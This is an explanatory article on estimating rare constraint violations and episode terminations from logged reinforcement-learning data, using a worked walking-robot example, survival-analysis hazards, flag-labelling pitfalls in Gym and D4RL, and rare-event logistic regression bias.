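# Learning Rare Constraint Violations and Episode Terminations from Logged Data

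## What logs record about failures, and what is learned from them

Offline safety evaluation uses records of past operation to estimate how often a control system will fail before anyone runs it. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system takes a sequence of actions and receives numerical rewards for the results. The estimate is needed beforehand because a trial can do damage. A badly tuned walking robot can break its own legs, and a surgical robot can hurt a patient. Learning from existing logs avoids this risk, but the logs usually contain few failures, so a model has few examples from which to learn what leads to one.

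### Episodes, policies and costs

An episode is one run of a system from a starting state to an end. At each step the system is in some state (for a walking robot, its joint angles, speeds and torso height), a policy picks an action, and the system moves to a new state. The policy can be a neural network, a hand-written controller or a person with a joystick, as long as it supplies an action, or a probability for each action, in each state.

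Logged data are a fixed record of such episodes, with their states, actions, costs and endings. The behaviour policy is the one that produced them. The target policy is the one whose safety is being evaluated, and it may never have been run. *Variational Latent Branching Model for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes the general task of using the behaviour policy's episodes to estimate the total reward that the target policy would collect. For safety, the quantity of interest is cost instead of reward.

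A cost is a number attached to a step, usually 1 if the step violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, use the standard formulation, the constrained Markov decision process, in which the policy $\pi$ must keep its expected total cost under a limit $d$ that people choose:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d$$

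*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says limits on cumulative cost are popular because that cost resembles the sum of rewards that algorithms already estimate. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents such limits alongside two alternatives, a ban on visiting unsafe states and a limit that applies at every step.

With 0/1 costs, the sum counts harmful steps. In that case, As and colleagues describe the constraint as a bound on the probability of visiting harmful states, which is right only for small limits. The probability of at least one harmful step can't exceed the expected number of harmful steps, so a limit of 0.1 caps that probability at 10%. But their experiments used a limit of 25 over a 1,000-step episode, and a limit above 1 doesn't cap the probability.

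*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a limit on expected cost to bound the probability of any violation. It assigns a cost of $1-\delta/(T+1)$ to each unsafe step and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each safe step, so the total cost over $T+1$ steps is the number of unsafe steps minus $\delta$. If the expected total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$, and so is the probability of having any. With discounting, which gives later steps less weight, this holds only approximately. The converse fails because a policy can have a low probability of violation and still have a high expected number of unsafe steps. For example, a policy that spends 50 steps in a forbidden zone in one episode out of 100 averages 0.5 unsafe steps per episode, the same as a policy that enters it for a single step in every second episode, but the first has a 1% chance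 of a violation and the second a 50% chance.

### A log of 2,000 walks

Take an invented log of a walking robot: 2,000 episodes, a limit of 500 steps, and 200 falls. The other 1,800 episodes ran to the limit with the robot still upright, so they ended in a timeout and not a failure. If falls come on average halfway, the log has

$$1{,}800 \times 500 + 200 \times 250 = 950{,}000 \text{ steps.}$$

Two hundred of those steps are labeled "fall", or one in 4,750. Some logs contain even fewer failures. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) deals with logs in which unsafe samples are scarce or missing.

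One in ten logged episodes ended in a fall, but that is the behaviour policy's fall rate. A target policy that takes longer strides will reach different states, some of which may be more dangerous. Finding out whether they are requires working out which states the target policy would reach.

### The learned simulator

The usual answer is to learn a simulator from the log and run the target policy inside it. It has a dynamics model, which predicts the next state, a cost predictor and a termination predictor. One pass through the loop goes like this:

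1. The target policy picks an action for the current state.
2. The dynamics model draws a next state. In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) it predicts the change from the current state instead of the new state itself.
3. The cost predictor gives the probability that this step violates the constraint, and the loop adds it to a running total.
4. The termination predictor gives the probability that the episode ends here. A random draw with that probability decides whether to stop or go back to the first step.

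The estimate is the average over many simulated episodes, called rollouts. Gao and colleagues ran 50 rollouts per target policy. Several of their test environments, including the simulated legged robots Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, can end an episode before the step limit, so they added a small network that outputs the probability of termination from the latent state, the compressed description that their model uses.

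Across 32 tasks, their model reached the best level on 31 for ranking the target policies correctly and on 15 for the absolute error of the estimated return. Ranking policies is a slightly different problem from checking a safety limit, which requires an accurate absolute estimate. Neither measure tests the termination predictor separately.

The termination predictor is also a standard part of Dreamer, a widely used family of learned simulators, where it is usually called a continuation flag (1 minus the termination probability). The second version, in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), used it to estimate the chance of an episode ending during simulated practice. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) and *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describe reward and continuation predictors but no cost predictor. *SafeDreamer* (Huang,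 Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds a cost predictor, but its training loss has no term for termination. This does little harm in its main tests, where every evaluation episode lasts 1,000 steps, but a walking robot needs both cost and termination predictors.

Sometimes neither predictor has to be learned. If "fallen" means that the torso is below 40 centimetres, and the state includes torso height, one line of code can detect a fall. *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2021) computes costs and terminations by fixed rules to avoid adding further bias to the expected cost. Such a rule is exact, but it can still give the wrong result if the predicted torso height is wrong.

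### The loss

Where the rule is unknown, or the state leaves out what the rule needs, the predictors learn from labels. Let $y_t$ be 1 if the event happened at step $t$ and 0 if it did not, and let $p_t$ be the predicted probability. Training minimises the Bernoulli cross-entropy:

$$L = -\sum_t \left[\, y_t \log p_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-p_t) \,\right]$$

A step where the robot fell adds $-\log p_t$ to the loss, a term that is large when the predictor gave the fall a low probability. Every other step adds $-\log(1-p_t)$, which penalises false alarms. The cost predictor in the work by As and colleagues is a binary classifier trained this way, with extra weight on the unsafe steps. Gao and colleagues add the log-likelihood of the termination label to the objective for the rest of their model.

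If a predictor ignores the state and gives every step in the robot's log the same probability of falling, its loss is lowest when that probability equals the base rate, 200/950,000, or about 0.00021. Each fall then adds about 8.5 to the loss, and each safe step adds about 0.0002. A predictor that gave every step a probability of zero would be right on 99.98% of steps, but its loss would be infinite because each fall would add −log(0).

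### From one step to a whole episode

Someone deciding whether to switch the robot on wants to know the chance of a fall within the episode, and a probability of 0.00021 per step means little to them. Survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients live or machines run, provides the tools for estimating the chance over a whole episode.

The central quantity is the hazard, $h_t$. *A Scalable Discrete-Time Survival Model for Neural Networks* (2018) defines it as the probability of failing in an interval, given survival up to its beginning. To get through step 1 the robot must not fail there, which has probability $1-h_1$. Having got through step 1, it gets through step 2 with probability $1-h_2$, so it survives both with probability $(1-h_1)(1-h_2)$. Carry on to step $T$ and subtract from 1:

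$$P(\text{failure by step } T) = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t)$$

For the robot, a constant hazard of 0.00021 over 500 steps gives a fall probability of $1 - 0.99979^{500}$, or about 10%, per episode. As expected, this matches the 200 falls in 2,000 episodes.

Learning a hazard requires no special training. *Continuous and Discrete-Time Survival Prediction with Neural Networks* (2019) shows that the likelihood of survival data, written in terms of hazards, is exactly the cross-entropy above, and credits this result to Brown in 1975. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) writes it as a sum over individuals and time steps, in which anyone who had not failed when observation stopped has only zeros as labels. A robot still upright at the step limit is such a case and contributes 500 zeros. Leaving out these episodes would make the estimated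 hazard too high. Training on the 200 falling episodes alone would give an average hazard of 200/50,000, or 0.004, and the formula would then give an 86% chance of falling.

The derivation in the 2019 work assumes that observation stops at a time independent of the time of failure. This holds when a fixed step limit ends the episode, but not when an operator grabs the robot whenever it wobbles.

A constant hazard is a crude description of walking. A robot that takes 499 steps with no risk and one step with a 10% risk has the same chance of falling as one with a risk of 0.00021 at every step. A useful predictor has to find the risky step, so it takes the state (and often the action) as input, and the hazard changes along each rollout. Averaging the formula over many rollouts then gives the failure probability of the target policy.

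Counting the rollouts that end in a fall also gives an estimate of the failure probability, but a noisy one. With 50 rollouts and a true failure probability of 10%, about five would end in a fall, and the estimate would have a standard error of about four percentage points. Multiplying the survival probabilities instead removes the noise from randomly sampling when each rollout stops, but it does not correct errors in the hazards. Some methods skip the rollout and train a safety critic to estimate the chance of later failure directly.

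Discounting can also distort the number. As and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.995 for safety, which means that a cost $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $0.995^t$. For the robot, a fall 250 steps ahead would count for only 0.29, and the 10% chance of falling would become a discounted cost of about 0.04. This cost is no longer the probability of a fall, though it may be a sensible quantity to optimise.

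### What errors do to the total

Some costs can recur within an episode. In a racing task, Huang and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to every step on which a wheel skids, and a Dreamer agent trained without regard to cost averaged about 580 per episode. A fall ends the episode, so it happens at most once. Whoever builds the simulator partly decides which failures can recur. For example, one approach in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* alters the transitions when the policy visits an unsafe state, which changes what can follow a violation.

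With recurring costs, errors in the cost predictor add up. If it misses a tenth of the skids, the total is a tenth too low, and a policy with 580 skids still looks terrible. Small false costs cause more trouble. An error of 0.002 per step is hard to notice on any one step but comes to 2 over 1,000 steps. Huang and colleagues' models could give a small positive cost even in a completely safe state. With a limit of zero, their planner might have found no acceptable trajectory, so they set the limit at 2 for the image-based tasks.

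Errors in predicting termination are harder to reason about because they change which steps the rollout includes. When the predictor misses a fall, the rollout continues past the crash and the estimated failure probability drops. A predictor that gives only half the true hazard puts the robot's chance of falling at about 5% instead of 10%. Estimates of recurring costs can rise instead. If the robot also incurs a cost of 1 at each step when its torso is too low, missing a fall at step 250 can add up to 250 further steps of cost. The log has no data for the states in those steps because recording stopped at the fall. Reward can also accumulate after a missed termination. *Maximum Entropy Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes a termination classifier so that the agent does not optimise reward in states it could never reach because the episode would already have ended.

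A false termination leaves out every cost that would have come later in the rollout. With a false alarm rate of 0.001 per step and no real falls, about 39% of 500-step rollouts would stop early, and the average length would drop to 394 steps. If recurring costs are spread evenly, 21% of them would be left out. The error therefore makes a policy look safer when safety is measured by total cost, but more dangerous when every stop counts as a failure.

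An early experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, shows how much longer a controller can survive in a learned simulator than in the real environment. They trained a model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of steps survived, up to 2,100. The model predicted the next frame and whether the player would die in it. With the model's randomness at its lowest setting, a controller trained inside the model survived an average of 2,086 steps there but 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than a random policy (210).

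In early trials, Ha and Schmidhuber noticed the controller moving in a way that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing in some rollouts. That left no death to predict, so the termination predictor may not have been to blame. Training a controller inside the model is also a harsher test than evaluating a target policy from a log, because it rewards the controller for finding the model's mistakes, which a policy fixed beforehand would come across only by accident.

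## How violation and termination labels go wrong

In the calculations so far, we assumed that the walking robot's labels were correct, with 200 steps marked "fall" and all others marked safe. In real logs, software may record a timeout as a failure, or an operator may catch the robot before it hits the ground. A predictor that fits such labels very well can still give the wrong fall rate.

### One flag for two kinds of ending

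Much reinforcement learning code runs on Gym, a software interface between agents and simulated environments, or on its successor Gymnasium. Before version 0.26, Gym returned a single "done" flag at each step, which was true if the episode had ended for any reason. A separate entry gave the reason, and many programmers overlooked it. *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that a large number of implementations treated termination the same as truncation, where an episode is cut off early, for example by a time limit. It also reports that only one of the top four search results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 handled the difference correctly (DQN is a standard learning algorithm).

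In the robot's log, "done" is true 2,000 times, and in 1,800 of those cases the robot is still upright. Reading the flag as "fall" gives a base rate of 2,000/950,000, or 0.0021 per step. With a constant hazard, that makes the chance of falling within 500 steps 65% instead of 10%. The count also can't measure safety, because every episode ends exactly once and the total would be 2,000 whether the robot fell every time or never. Giving the positive steps extra weight in training would make this error worse.

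A predictor that takes the state as input does no better. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that, without information about the remaining time, timeouts look like random endings that could happen in any state. Their apparent frequency depends on the behaviour policy. The chance of ending in the starting state looks like $1/T$ if the agent stays there for a whole episode of $T$ steps, and zero if it always leaves at once. The robot's timeouts happen during ordinary strides, so the predictor would assign a risk of about 0.002 to normal walking. If the step number were added as an input, the predicted hazard would be correct through step 499 but jump to 1 at step 500, so every simulated episode would end in a "fall".

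For a termination predictor the remedy is to label the timeout step 0. Pardo and colleagues work out the equivalent for algorithms that estimate the future reward $v(s)$ from a state by adding one step's reward to the estimate for the next state, a technique known as bootstrapping. For a step with reward $r$ that leads to state $s'$, with discount factor $\gamma$, the training target is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the environment ended the episode} \\ r + \gamma\, v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a timeout} \end{cases}$$

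The second line includes $v(s')$ at a timeout because the robot could have continued. With this rule, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found a smaller benefit for legged robots, about 10% to 20% more total reward.

Another of Pardo and colleagues' experiments is closer to learning from a log, because the agent learned partly from stored past experience. It had to find its way through a grid within 200 steps. When it treated timeouts as terminations, a larger store made it learn much more slowly, but with the correct rule the size of the store had almost no effect. As the agent's policy changes, it times out in different states, so the old records become misleading, and a log from another policy consists entirely of such records.

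The standard offline datasets label terminations and timeouts separately. *D4RL* (Fu, 2020) introduced a collection of logs for testing offline methods. Its documentation lists an array called "terminals", for endings such as falling over, and another called "timeouts", for episodes that reach the maximum length. *A Strong Baseline for Batch Imitation Learning* (2023) describes the same pair of indicators, with a limit of 1,000 steps. But loading software can merge the two labels. By default, PyTorch's D4RL loader sets "done" to true for either ending, so a termination predictor trained on that field is trained with timeouts labeled as terminations.

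Separate termination and truncation flags still need interpreting. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* counts success as a termination, so a robot that reaches its charging dock may set the same flag as one that falls over. It counts leaving the permitted area as a truncation, its term for an ending imposed from outside the task, although this may be the violation a safety evaluation is meant to measure. Both flags can also be true at once because, according to the Farama Foundation's *v21 to v26 Migration Guide*, "truncated" is true at the time limit whether or not the agent has reached a terminal state. Code that keeps only terminations without truncation would therefore drop a fall that happens at the time limit.

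### Stops before contact

Someone usually tries to prevent a real robot from failing. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* describes data collection in which an outside intervention stops the robot whenever it comes close to hitting an obstacle. The last recorded state satisfies the constraint, although the robot's inertia would have carried it into the obstacle a moment later. The log therefore contains no collisions, and every step has a cost of zero.

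A state is feasible if at least one policy could avoid violations from there on:

$$S_f^* = \{\, s : \text{some policy } \pi \text{ keeps } c(s_t)=0 \text{ for all } t \ge 0 \text{, starting from } s_0 = s \,\}$$

A state outside this set can still have a cost of zero. A cart moving towards a wall at 2 metres per second, able to slow down by at most 2 metres per second each second, needs 1 metre to stop. When it is half a metre from the wall, no policy can prevent the crash, but the cost is still zero because the cart hasn't touched anything yet.

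Some stopped episodes end in states like this and others don't. A nervous operator also stops robots that would have recovered, and one policy may recover from a state that another can't. The outcome of a stopped episode is therefore unknown. Survival analysts call this censoring, which means we know only that the event had not happened when observation ended.

To see how much the treatment of these stops matters, suppose 250 of the robot's 2,000 episodes reach a deep wobble, and the robot either falls or recovers on the next step. Without help, it falls in 80% of these wobbles, which gives the usual 200 falls. Now suppose an operator catches the robot in 200 of the wobbles and happens to be looking away in the other 50, of which 40 end in a fall. The log now has 40 falls, 200 catches and 1,760 timeouts.

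| Treatment of the 200 catches | Estimated hazard at a wobble | Estimated falls per episode |
|---|---|---|
| As safe steps | 40/250 = 16% | 2% |
| As falls | 240/250 = 96% | 12% |
| As unknown, leaving out that step | 40/50 = 80% | 10% |

Leaving out the step gives the right answer here only if the predictor can detect a wobble. If the predictor uses one constant hazard, removing 200 of about 940,000 steps changes almost nothing, and the estimated chance of falling would be 2.1%. Discarding the stopped episodes would give 40 falls in 1,800 episodes, or 2.2%.

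The third row also depends on the operator looking away at random. If the operator lets mild wobbles go and catches the bad ones, the 50 uncaught wobbles are milder than the rest, so 80% would be too high a fall rate for them and too low for the others. Logging more state helps only if it includes whatever the operator was reacting to. If the operator catches all 250 wobbles, none has a known outcome. The robot might have fallen in none of those episodes or in all of them, so the fall rate could be anywhere between 0% and 12.5%. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting a single number.

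A timeout is also a form of censoring, and even a fixed limit can mislead if the policy receives the remaining time as an input. When Pardo and colleagues gave a simulated hopping robot this input, it learned to throw itself forward just before a 300-step limit to gain distance, and would have fallen if the simulation had continued. A log would record those episodes as timeouts with no fall, and they would be poor evidence about a target policy that has to keep hopping for longer.

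### Stops that depend on the past

An operator may also stop a robot that is steady at the moment, having watched it stumble three times. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model this situation as a Termination Markov Decision Process. An observer attaches a hidden penalty $c(s_t,a_t)$ to each step and adds the penalties up. At step $h$, the observer ends the episode with probability

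$$P(\text{stop at step } h) = \rho\!\left(\sum_{t=1}^{h} c(s_t,a_t) - b\right), \qquad \rho(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The number $b$ sets how likely a stop is before any penalties have built up. Penalties can be negative, so good behaviour can make up for earlier mistakes.

If $b$ is 10 and each stumble adds 3, the chance of a stop on any given step is about 0.005% before the first stumble, 0.09% after one, 1.8% after two and 27% after three. The robot's posture may be identical in all four cases. A predictor given only the current state must then assign them all the same probability, the average over the histories in the log. If the behaviour policy rarely stumbled, that average is close to 0.005%, which is far too low for a target policy that stumbles often. More data from the same behaviour policy wouldn't correct the estimate.

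Tennenholtz and colleagues show that the current state and the accumulated penalty are enough to choose the best actions, without the rest of the history. The formula needs only the accumulated penalty, which a simulator can track as one extra number.

The penalties are unknown at first, but every logged step gives information about them, including the steps on which the observer let the robot continue. Tennenholtz and colleagues choose the penalties that make the recorded stops and non-stops most likely, which leads to the same cross-entropy as for a hazard, plus a term that discourages large penalties. They prove that the error for a given state and action shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. However, their bound is weak where the stop probability is close to 0 or 1, because one more penalty barely changes the probability there. When stops are rare, the stop probability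 is close to 0 for most of the log.

In their practical version, the observer forgets old mistakes, so the sum covers only a recent window of steps. They tested it in a driving game. Five people watched recordings and ended the drive when they felt "continual discomfort", which produced 512 examples of stops. A model trained on these examples then acted as the passenger. An agent that used the learned penalties reached an average reward of 8.3, compared with 7.4 for an agent that lost reward for each stop and 5.0 for an agent that could read the history but had no learned penalties. Setting the window length wrong by a factor of two had little effect in most of the tests.

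These results support the idea that history matters, but they are weaker evidence about predicting stops from a log. The agents collected their own data, the experiments measured reward instead of the accuracy of the stop probabilities, and with only five runs per method the gap between 8.3 and 7.4 is within the noise. A predicted stop is also different from a predicted failure. Passengers stop a car because it makes them uncomfortable, and if the target policy will run with nobody watching, the chance that someone would have stopped it is the wrong quantity to predict. Later methods treat such stops as feedback for learning the constraint itself.

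### Nothing after the fall

Even a perfectly labeled log has no data from after a failure, because recording stops there. In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) give a good reason for stopping. They trained simulated characters to walk and do backflips, and ended the episode whenever the torso or head touched the ground. They argue that without this rule, most of the early data would show a character struggling on the ground, and the network would use much of its capacity on those states. They compare this to class imbalance in ordinary classification.

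Someone who wants to predict falls has the opposite imbalance. Each failed episode provides one positive step, however long it lasted. If the recorder had kept running until step 500 after each of the 200 falls, the log would have another 50,000 steps of a fallen robot, and about one step in 20 would be positive instead of one in 4,750. The extra steps would help a cost predictor that has to recognise a robot on the floor, but they would do little for predicting falls, because they would come from the same 200 events and show what happened afterwards.

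The gap also affects how costs add up. If a low torso costs 1 per step and the log ends at the fall, a robot that falls at step 100 may collect a cost of 1, while one that walks in a crouch for 100 steps collects 100, so falling looks better by total cost. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) reports a related bias in programs that learn by imitation, many of which wrongly give terminal states a value of zero. It includes two small tests, one with a reward of −1 per step, where ending early is best, and one with +1, where continuing is best. Two implementations of one algorithm prolonged episodes in both tests, and a third ended them early in both. A fall therefore needs its own label or penalty, separate from the costs that can recur.

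### The missing last state

The state after an episode's last action shows the failure, but software often loses it. To save time, many programs run several copies of an environment in parallel and restart each copy as soon as its episode ends. *Deep Dive* (Towers, 2025) explains that in one of Gymnasium's modes the restart happens within the same step, so the state returned is the first state of the new episode, and the true final state is in a separate entry called "final_obs". A program that doesn't read that entry will record that the robot leaned over at 45 centimetres, took an action, and was then standing in its starting pose.

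The effect on the predictor depends on its inputs. If it uses the state and action before the fall, it still has the right data. If it uses the next state, it learns that the starting pose means "fall" in 200 of 2,000 cases, so it gives a robot standing still a 10% chance of having fallen. The dynamics model learns from the same records that a deep lean sometimes leads straight back to standing. If a fall means a torso below 40 centimetres, the log contains no state in which the robot has fallen.

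Gymnasium's default parallel mode instead restarts the environment on the step after an episode ends. This preserves the final state but adds a false transition from it to the next starting pose, which Towers advises leaving out or masking. In older data, the final state may be permanently lost. Gym versions before 0.22 did not return it, so PyTorch's *VecGymEnvTransform* substitutes "not a number" values.

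Copies of the same dataset can differ in how they handle the last step of an episode. The release notes for TensorFlow's version of D4RL's Hopper logs list one update that added a marker for the last step and another that took the next observation into account. The PyTorch loader for D4RL has a mode that, according to its documentation, discards the last timestep of each trajectory by default. If it does so even when a trajectory ends in a fall, it removes all 200 positive steps.

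### Checks to run before training

*Learning to Locomote* (2020) remarks that the handling of episode endings is often overlooked or left undocumented, so the log itself may be the only evidence of how it was made. A few checks catch most of the errors above:

- Count the endings by cause. For the robot, 200 falls and 1,800 timeouts should add up to 2,000 episodes. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that recorded segments in D4RL need not form complete episodes, so a segment may end with no flag at all. Its outcome is unknown.
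- Plot the episode lengths. A large group of terminations exactly at the step limit suggests that someone merged the flags. Episodes that stop at irregular lengths with neither flag set suggest an operator or an emergency stop.
- Compare the last next-state of each episode with the starting states, and search for missing values. If most falls end with the torso at standing height, the restart has overwritten the final state.
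- Where a rule for failure exists, such as the 40-centimetre threshold, apply it to the whole log and compare the result with the flags.
- Ask the people who ran the robot who could stop it, and why they did. Then look at the last second or two before a sample of the stops, along with similar moments when nobody stepped in. If there are no such moments, the log can't give a failure rate for those states.
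- Repeat the counts on the data as the training code receives it, after all loading and filtering.

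## Why few recorded failures give unreliable predictions

Suppose every label in the robot's log is now correct. A predictor still has to learn which states are dangerous from 200 falls in 950,000 steps. Even with so few falls, the simplest kind of predictor gets their total number exactly right on its training data, but it misjudges which states are dangerous.

### The right average in the wrong places

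Logistic regression turns the inputs $x_t$ at each step (lean, speed and so on) into the log-odds of failure, using a slope for each input and a constant $\alpha$ called the intercept:

$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \alpha + \beta^\top x_t$$

Fitting the model means choosing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to minimise the cross-entropy. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ is zero, which gives

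$$\sum_t (y_t - p_t) = 0$$

The predicted probabilities therefore add up to 200, the number of falls in the log. This holds however rare the falls are, as long as training doesn't give them extra weight or penalize the intercept. Actuaries, who price insurance against rare claims, call this the balance property, and *The Balance Property* (2026) notes that it is easy to verify on the training data. According to *Autocalibration and Tweedie-dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning* (2021), the property also holds within each category of a categorical input. If the robot's model had floor type as an input, the predicted probabilities for carpet would add up to the number of falls on carpet.

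A predictor can pass this check and still be badly wrong. In the deep-wobble example, 250 episodes reach a deep wobble, the robot falls in 80% of them, and nothing else causes a fall. If the predictor gives a deep wobble a hazard of 0.4 instead of 0.8, those hazards add up to only 100 of the 200 falls. To pass the check, its hazards over the remaining 949,750 steps must add up to the other 100, or about 0.0001 per step.

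| Policy | Episodes with a deep wobble | True fall rate | Predicted fall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 12.5% | 10% | about 10% |
| Target policy with long strides | 50% | 40% | about 24% |
| Target policy that never wobbles | 0% | 0% | about 5% |

The two errors cancel only for the behaviour policy. The predictor underestimates the risk of the dangerous policy and overestimates the risk of the safe one.

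One way to end up with such a predictor is to use a model that is too simple. Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, worked out what happens when the number of failures stays fixed and the number of safe cases grows without limit. The intercept falls towards minus infinity, but under mild conditions the slopes settle at values that depend on the failures only through the average of their inputs, $\bar{x}$. If the inputs of the safe cases follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, the limit is

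$$\beta = \Sigma_0^{-1}(\bar{x} - \mu_0)$$

Suppose half of the robot's falls start from a lean of 20 degrees forwards and half from 20 degrees backwards, and the robot is upright on average when it walks safely. The average lean at a fall is also zero, so the slope for lean is zero, and an upright robot gets the same predicted risk as one leaning 20 degrees. Using the size of the lean as an input would solve this, but someone has to know that the robot falls both forwards and backwards.

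Owen checked the result on 29,812 chemical compounds, of which 608 were active. Replacing each active compound with the average of all 608 changed the slopes little compared with the slopes' sampling error. Goldman and Zhang (2022), in *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, found that in the same limit the variance of the slope also depends on the failures only through their average.

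With many inputs and few failures, a model can instead make high risks too high and low risks too low, which gives a calibration slope below the ideal value of 1. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) measured this slope on simulated data with ten inputs. With 3,000 cases and about 30 events, ordinary logistic regression averaged 0.51 when the inputs had weak effects and 0.85 when they had strong ones. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, gave 1.35 and 1.11, so it scored dangerous cases too low and safe ones too high.

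Ridge regression also had the smallest error in the predicted probabilities in all but one of the settings. But that error is averaged over all cases, and when 1% of cases are events, most of those cases are safe. A method can therefore have a small average error while underestimating the probability of an event in the few states that matter most for safety.

### How large the small-sample bias is

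King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, warned that logistic regression can "sharply underestimate" the probability of rare events. For a model with one input whose slope is fixed at 1, they derived the approximate bias of the estimated intercept $\hat\alpha$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $\bar{p}$ the average probability of the event:

$$E(\hat\alpha - \alpha) \approx \frac{\bar{p} - 0.5}{n\,\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}$$

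When events are rare, the bias in the estimated log-odds is close to −1 divided by twice the number of events. With 200 falls, the bias is about −0.0025, which lowers the estimated odds of a fall by 0.25%. With five falls, it is about −0.1, which lowers them by almost 10%.

This is consistent with the balance property because the formula is about the logarithm of the odds, not the predicted number of falls. Suppose the true rate would produce five falls on average, and two logs contain three and seven. The average count is five, so the estimated rate is right on average. But $\log(3/5)$ is −0.51 and $\log(7/5)$ is 0.34, which average −0.09. The estimated log-odds are therefore too low on average, even though the predicted number of falls is right on average.

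The bias is also small compared with sampling error. With 200 falls, the standard error of the overall log-odds is about $1/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.07, which is 28 times the bias. With five falls, the standard error is about 0.45. Five falls in 2,000 episodes is a rate of 0.25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.08% to 0.58%, so correcting a 10% bias would make little difference.

The effect can be larger at particular inputs. King and Zeng compared ordinary predictions with those of their preferred correction, which raises small probabilities by averaging over the uncertainty in the slopes. With 20,000 observations, about 30 of them events, the largest gap between the two methods still averaged 1.8 percentage points, though this doesn't show which was closer to the truth. The correction had the smallest error in their own simulations with one input. In Puhr and colleagues' simulations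 with ten inputs, it was the worst method in almost all settings, and with 3,000 cases and about 30 events it overestimated the event rate by about 36%.

Firth's method, a widely used alternative, adds a penalty to the fit that works like a few extra observations, half of them failures. Its main advantage is that it always gives a finite estimate. If all five falls in a log happened at leans above 30 degrees and every safe step stayed below 30, a steeper slope would always fit better, so ordinary logistic regression would have no best slope. Statisticians call this separation, and it is more likely when there are fewer failures.

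The extra observations also raise the average prediction. Puhr and colleagues give an example with 5 events among 100 cases without a risk factor and 1 event among 5 cases with it. The ordinary fit predicts 5% and 20%, for an average of 5.71%. Firth's method adds half a case to each of the four cells of the table, so it predicts 5.44% and 25%, and the average rises to 6.38%. Their rough formula for a model with $k$ events, $N$ observations and $m$ inputs gives an average of

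$$\frac{k + (m+1)/2}{N + m + 1}$$

For the robot with ten inputs, this adds 5.5 falls to the 200 and makes the rate about 3% too high. If the log had only five falls, the same addition would more than double the rate. The simplest fix is to keep Firth's slopes and refit only the intercept, which restores the balance property.

### Counting failures instead of steps

The number of positive steps in a log matters more than their proportion, even when the proportion is as low as one in 4,750. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, says that 20 events among 1,000 observations are a problem, 200 among 10,000 may be enough, and 2,000 among 100,000 are plenty, although the proportion is 2% each time. Twenty events among 100,000 observations would still be a problem. When a reader had two events among 214 cases, Allison replied that nothing useful could be done. He also mentions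 a common rule of thumb, at least ten events per estimated coefficient, which would allow about 20 coefficients for the robot's log.

Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved a precise version of this. In standard theory the error of a fitted coefficient shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Wang let the events become rarer as the data grew, while their number $n_1$ still increased, and showed that

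$$\sqrt{n_1}\,(\hat\theta - \theta) \to \mathcal{N}(0, V)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the intercept and slopes together. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of events. In a simulation with a true slope of 1, Wang increased the data from 1,000 rows with about 20 events to 1,000,000 rows with about 160. The typical error in the slope fell from 0.25 to 0.08, a factor of three, which is what eight times as many events should give. A thousand times as much ordinary data would have reduced it by a factor of about 32.

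Adding uneventful data to a log therefore does little to improve predictions of failure. Another 2,000 episodes of uneventful walking on a flat floor would double the number of steps in the robot's log, but the predictor would be hardly any better at distinguishing dangerous states from safe ones. The same is true of adding quiet motorway miles to a driving log. The extra walking episodes would also halve the robot's overall fall rate, from 10% to 5%, which is misleading if the robot will mostly work on stairs.

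Most of the safe rows are therefore unnecessary. In another of Wang's simulations, with 100,000 rows and about 400 events, keeping a tenth of the safe rows gave almost the same accuracy as keeping all of them. Keeping one in 200, which left roughly as many safe rows as events, noticeably reduced accuracy. Dropping safe rows shifts the intercept, which then needs correcting.

Some safe steps are more important to keep than others, though. Wang's proof assumes that failure becomes unlikely in every state as the average rate falls, and a deep wobble with an 80% chance of a fall doesn't fit that assumption. In the variance formula that King and Zeng use, each observation has a weight of $p(1-p)$. A step at a deep wobble has a weight of 0.16, while a step at the base rate has about 0.00021, so the wobble counts as much as roughly 760 ordinary steps. Without the 50 wobbles from which the robot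 recovered, the estimated hazard would be 100% instead of 80%. Near misses like these are therefore the last safe steps to delete when thinning a log.

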